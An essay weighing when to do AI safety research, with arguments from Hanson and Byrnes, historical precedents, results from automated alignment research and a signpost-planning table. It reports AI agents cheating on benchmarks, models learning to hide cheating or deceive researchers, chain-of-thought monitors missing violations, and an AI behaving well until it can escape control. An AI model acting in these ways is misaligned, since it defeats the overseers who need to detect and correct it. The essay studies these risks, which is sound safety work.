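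In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson makes a more careful case for waiting. He writes that people have usually controlled systems by knowing in detail how they worked. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to the right places, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He sees little point in planning how to control AI systems long before anyone knows how they will do such tasks, and he argues that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later.

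In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson asks us to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war, which would have been far too early. He thinks people should build a field only shortly before they need it. He also worries that after decades of warnings about AI, the public will ignore them when an acute problem arrives.

Hanson accepts one exception. If AI could arrive suddenly, people would have to prepare beforehand, even if they expected a long wait. Suppose the average wait is 200 years and the chance is the same each year. The chance of arrival within ten years is then

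1 − (199/200)¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

which is high enough to justify work now. But if progress consists of many small steps, AI might arrive within 10% of the expected date, between 180 and 220 years from now, and people could safely wait. Hanson favours the second picture because most innovation is gradual.

The evidence from AI is mixed. Katja Grace's survey found mostly small improvements in algorithms, but Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains in language models up to 2023 to two changes. In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long given the extent to which companies have begun to automate AI research. But his argument requires only enough time between learning the details and facing the danger.

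### Reactors and recombinant DNA

The sceptic's historical claim is too strong. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Steven Byrnes points out that Enrico Fermi had worked out how to control a nuclear chain reaction before he built the first reactor. He used control rods that absorbed neutrons. Physicists had discovered in 1939 that uranium releases a small share of its neutrons seconds after fission, which slows the reaction enough for people to adjust the rods.

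People can understand how to control a technology without understanding everything needed to create it. Knowing that certain metals absorb neutrons, for example, was not enough to build a reactor. But Fermi already knew the materials and the layout, and his group had taken measurements on smaller piles of uranium and graphite. In the terms used for training methods, he had the recipe but not yet a working system. This supports Hanson's view that useful safety work needs a concrete design.

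His solution didn't make nuclear power permanently safe, either. In 1944 a large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, unexpectedly shut down because fission had produced xenon, which absorbs neutrons. Its engineers had left room for extra fuel as a precaution, and they overcame the problem by adding it. At Chernobyl in 1986, the control rods briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core. Byrnes attributes that accident to people who didn't follow best practice, but later investigators put more of the blame on the design.

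Biologists took precautions slightly later in the development of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They made the first such molecules in 1972, paused some experiments in 1974, and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules. The rules required stronger containment for experiments with greater estimated danger, and some experiments had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The biologists had time to do this between the first demonstrations and industry's adoption of the technique. Governments later relaxed many of the rules as the danger seemed smaller than people had feared.

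In both cases, people did useful safety work once they knew the basic method. They could wait until then because the danger didn't become extreme within months of the first success. People might not be able to wait as long with a new AI training method.

### Work that people can't leave to the end

Byrnes agrees that some safety work has to wait, since nobody can look for bugs in an AGI's source code before it exists. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, he argues that researchers doing this late work will know more but will work in much worse conditions. A careful company will expect a less careful one to release AGI if it holds back. It will also need to hire quickly, so it will get people who know less or need training.

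Researchers might also see a problem without knowing how to solve it. For example, they might catch an early AGI deceiving them and apply a fix that only makes it better at avoiding detection. Something like this has already happened on a small scale, when the model that Baker and colleagues penalised learned to hide its cheating. If the right response were to abandon the whole approach and start again, researchers might not have time.

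Research that must be done in sequence becomes a serious problem in Byrnes's scenario, where at most two years separate the first impressive systems from superintelligence. Suppose a safety measure needs six stages of research, one after another, and each takes six months however many people work on it. The measure takes three years, so to finish in time, researchers would have to start at least a year before the new paradigm produces impressive systems.

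Byrnes also thinks persuading nearly everyone involved can take decades, as it did with evolution and plate tectonics. The comparison may be too pessimistic. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most geologists didn't accept a version of it until the 1960s, but much of the best evidence came from ocean-floor surveys shortly before then. A convincing demonstration of danger could change minds much faster, although it might come too late to change how companies build the system.

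Byrnes also wants researchers to identify safer approaches to AGI early and speed them up. The Effective Altruism Forum sceptic doubts that this is possible. People have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that inventions arrive when the necessary knowledge is ready, regardless of what anyone prefers. This is a good reason to doubt that one laboratory can hold back an idea for long, but a weaker reason to doubt that money affects when inventions arrive, because the discoverers may all have been responding to the same demand.

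In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes says that having a solution 10 years before AGI would be better than having it just in time, and 20 years would be better still. That is probably true of a finished solution, but it ignores the difficulty of finding one so early. Researchers would have to start before a paradigm looks relevant, when they can foresee the least about it. The best projects to start that early have many stages and depend only on the family of methods, such as studying which reward functions would make a brain-like system care about people. Work that depends on a learning rate or a particular optimiser can wait.

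### Leaving the work to AI researchers

If AI systems could do years of safety research in weeks, people would have less reason to start early. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith favours trying extremely hard to use AI labour on alignment and examines how this could fail. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

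A larger test from Anthropic followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, checked its scores and tried again. The rules prohibited them from using test data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

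For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents improved results on all ten problems, and their leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

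Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human methods closed 20% on average. However, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human method.

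Luck also tends to inflate the best of 150 scores. If all the methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They see the result as a reason to have people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct contest.

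In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the idea of using one generation of AI to align the next. But Sonnet was improving the model's results on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

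They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The agents' dependence on earlier work may be a bigger problem for a new training method. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. In a single test, removing the literature review cut their score on that problem from 29.4% to 20.7%. With a new paradigm, the agents would have few safety papers to review and few benchmarks for its particular failures. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict each new generation's failures from those of earlier ones, but records of earlier failures would be least useful when developers had changed the paradigm.

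*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes a problem that could arise even if the AI systems doing the research were honest. Somebody eventually has to combine the evidence and judge whether the next system is safe, and people are often bad at this kind of judgement. If they train the AI systems by rewarding work that looks right to them, the remaining errors will be the ones they are least able to notice.

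Many agents with the same weights may also make the same mistake. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all fail when it is wrong, the chance that they all miss the system is at least 5%. In most sciences, later experiments would reveal the mistake, but in AI safety people might discover it only after releasing the dangerous system.

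Help from AI could also arrive too late. Systems that can do difficult safety research may appear at about the same time as dangerous ones, and would probably speed up capability research too. Suppose people would have 24 months to prepare without AI's help. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast, they have 2.4 months. If it also makes safety research five times as fast, they can do 12 months' worth in that time, half as much as they would have done otherwise.

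The speed of safety research relative to capability research matters more than its speed alone. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, because developers can measure success by revenue and try again after a failure. Chen and colleagues also suspect that alignment will improve more slowly, since some failures may appear only when an agent works for days.

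Byrnes's scenario is more favourable in one respect, because capable LLMs will already exist if a brain-like algorithm overtakes them. People could use those LLMs to study the new system before it becomes dangerous. They could prepare now by building benchmarks and collecting problems with known answers, which they would need to check the LLMs' work.

### Planning with signposts

People who can't predict the next training method can still decide in advance how they would respond to particular developments. In the early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and identify those that could fail. For each one, they choose a signpost, an observation that would show the assumption is becoming unreliable. They also choose shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and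 hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

If a plan assumes that leading models will reason in readable text, one signpost would be a fall in how much misbehaviour monitors catch by reading that text. Persuading developers not to reward the reasoning text would be a shaping action, and developing monitors for a model's internal states would be a hedging action.

A signpost has to come early enough for people to respond. London's flood planners expect the Thames Barrier to protect the city until about 2070, but they aim to choose its successor by 2040 because building one could take decades. They track the sea level and can decide sooner if the sea rises faster than expected.

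Early signposts give more false alarms, so the response should be small at first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new paradigm will overtake LLMs within three years. A certain test result would appear in 60% of the cases where it does and 10% of the cases where it doesn't. After seeing that result, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%.

That would justify paying a small team to investigate, but not redirecting the whole field. Here are four possible signposts for training methods. The exact thresholds are only suggestions.

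| Signpost | Response |
|---|---|
| A system that doesn't learn by imitating text or another model keeps improving on several unrelated tasks at three successive sizes | Pay five to ten researchers to try existing safety measures on it and record which ones fail |
| Such a system matches LLMs on general language tasks, including conversation and coding | Move a quarter of the researchers who work on LLM-specific measures, and ask developers not to enlarge the system until basic tests work on it |
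| Monitors that read the chain of thought miss more than 20% of misbehaviour in two successive leading models | Stop relying on these monitors in safety cases, and move their developers to monitors of internal states |
| A leading company releases a model whose parameters keep changing in use | Test each batch of updates before release, and keep an earlier version to return to |

A non-LLM system that matched LLMs on language would be an obvious signal, but on Byrnes's view it might leave two years or less to prepare, so the table includes an earlier signpost with a response that takes fewer resources. HRM-Text would not have triggered either, because it learns by imitating text. The signpost for monitors may be closer to being met. In the UK institute's simulation, a monitor that read GPT-6 Astra's full chain of thought missed about half the violations, although one test isn't enough to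 settle the matter.

Waiting for visible harm would be a mistake, because an AI system that wanted to escape human control might behave well until it expected to succeed. Byrnes points out that prisoners planning a breakout don't usually make a few feeble attempts first. Signposts should therefore measure how developers train systems and what those systems can do. This requires companies to share information, because outside researchers can't respond to changes that a company keeps secret. The public first heard about Astra's looped architecture, for example, from a press report.

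People may also be tempted to explain a signpost away, especially if responding would mean giving up their own project. They can make this harder by, in advance, writing down the exact test, naming an independent judge and setting aside money for the response.
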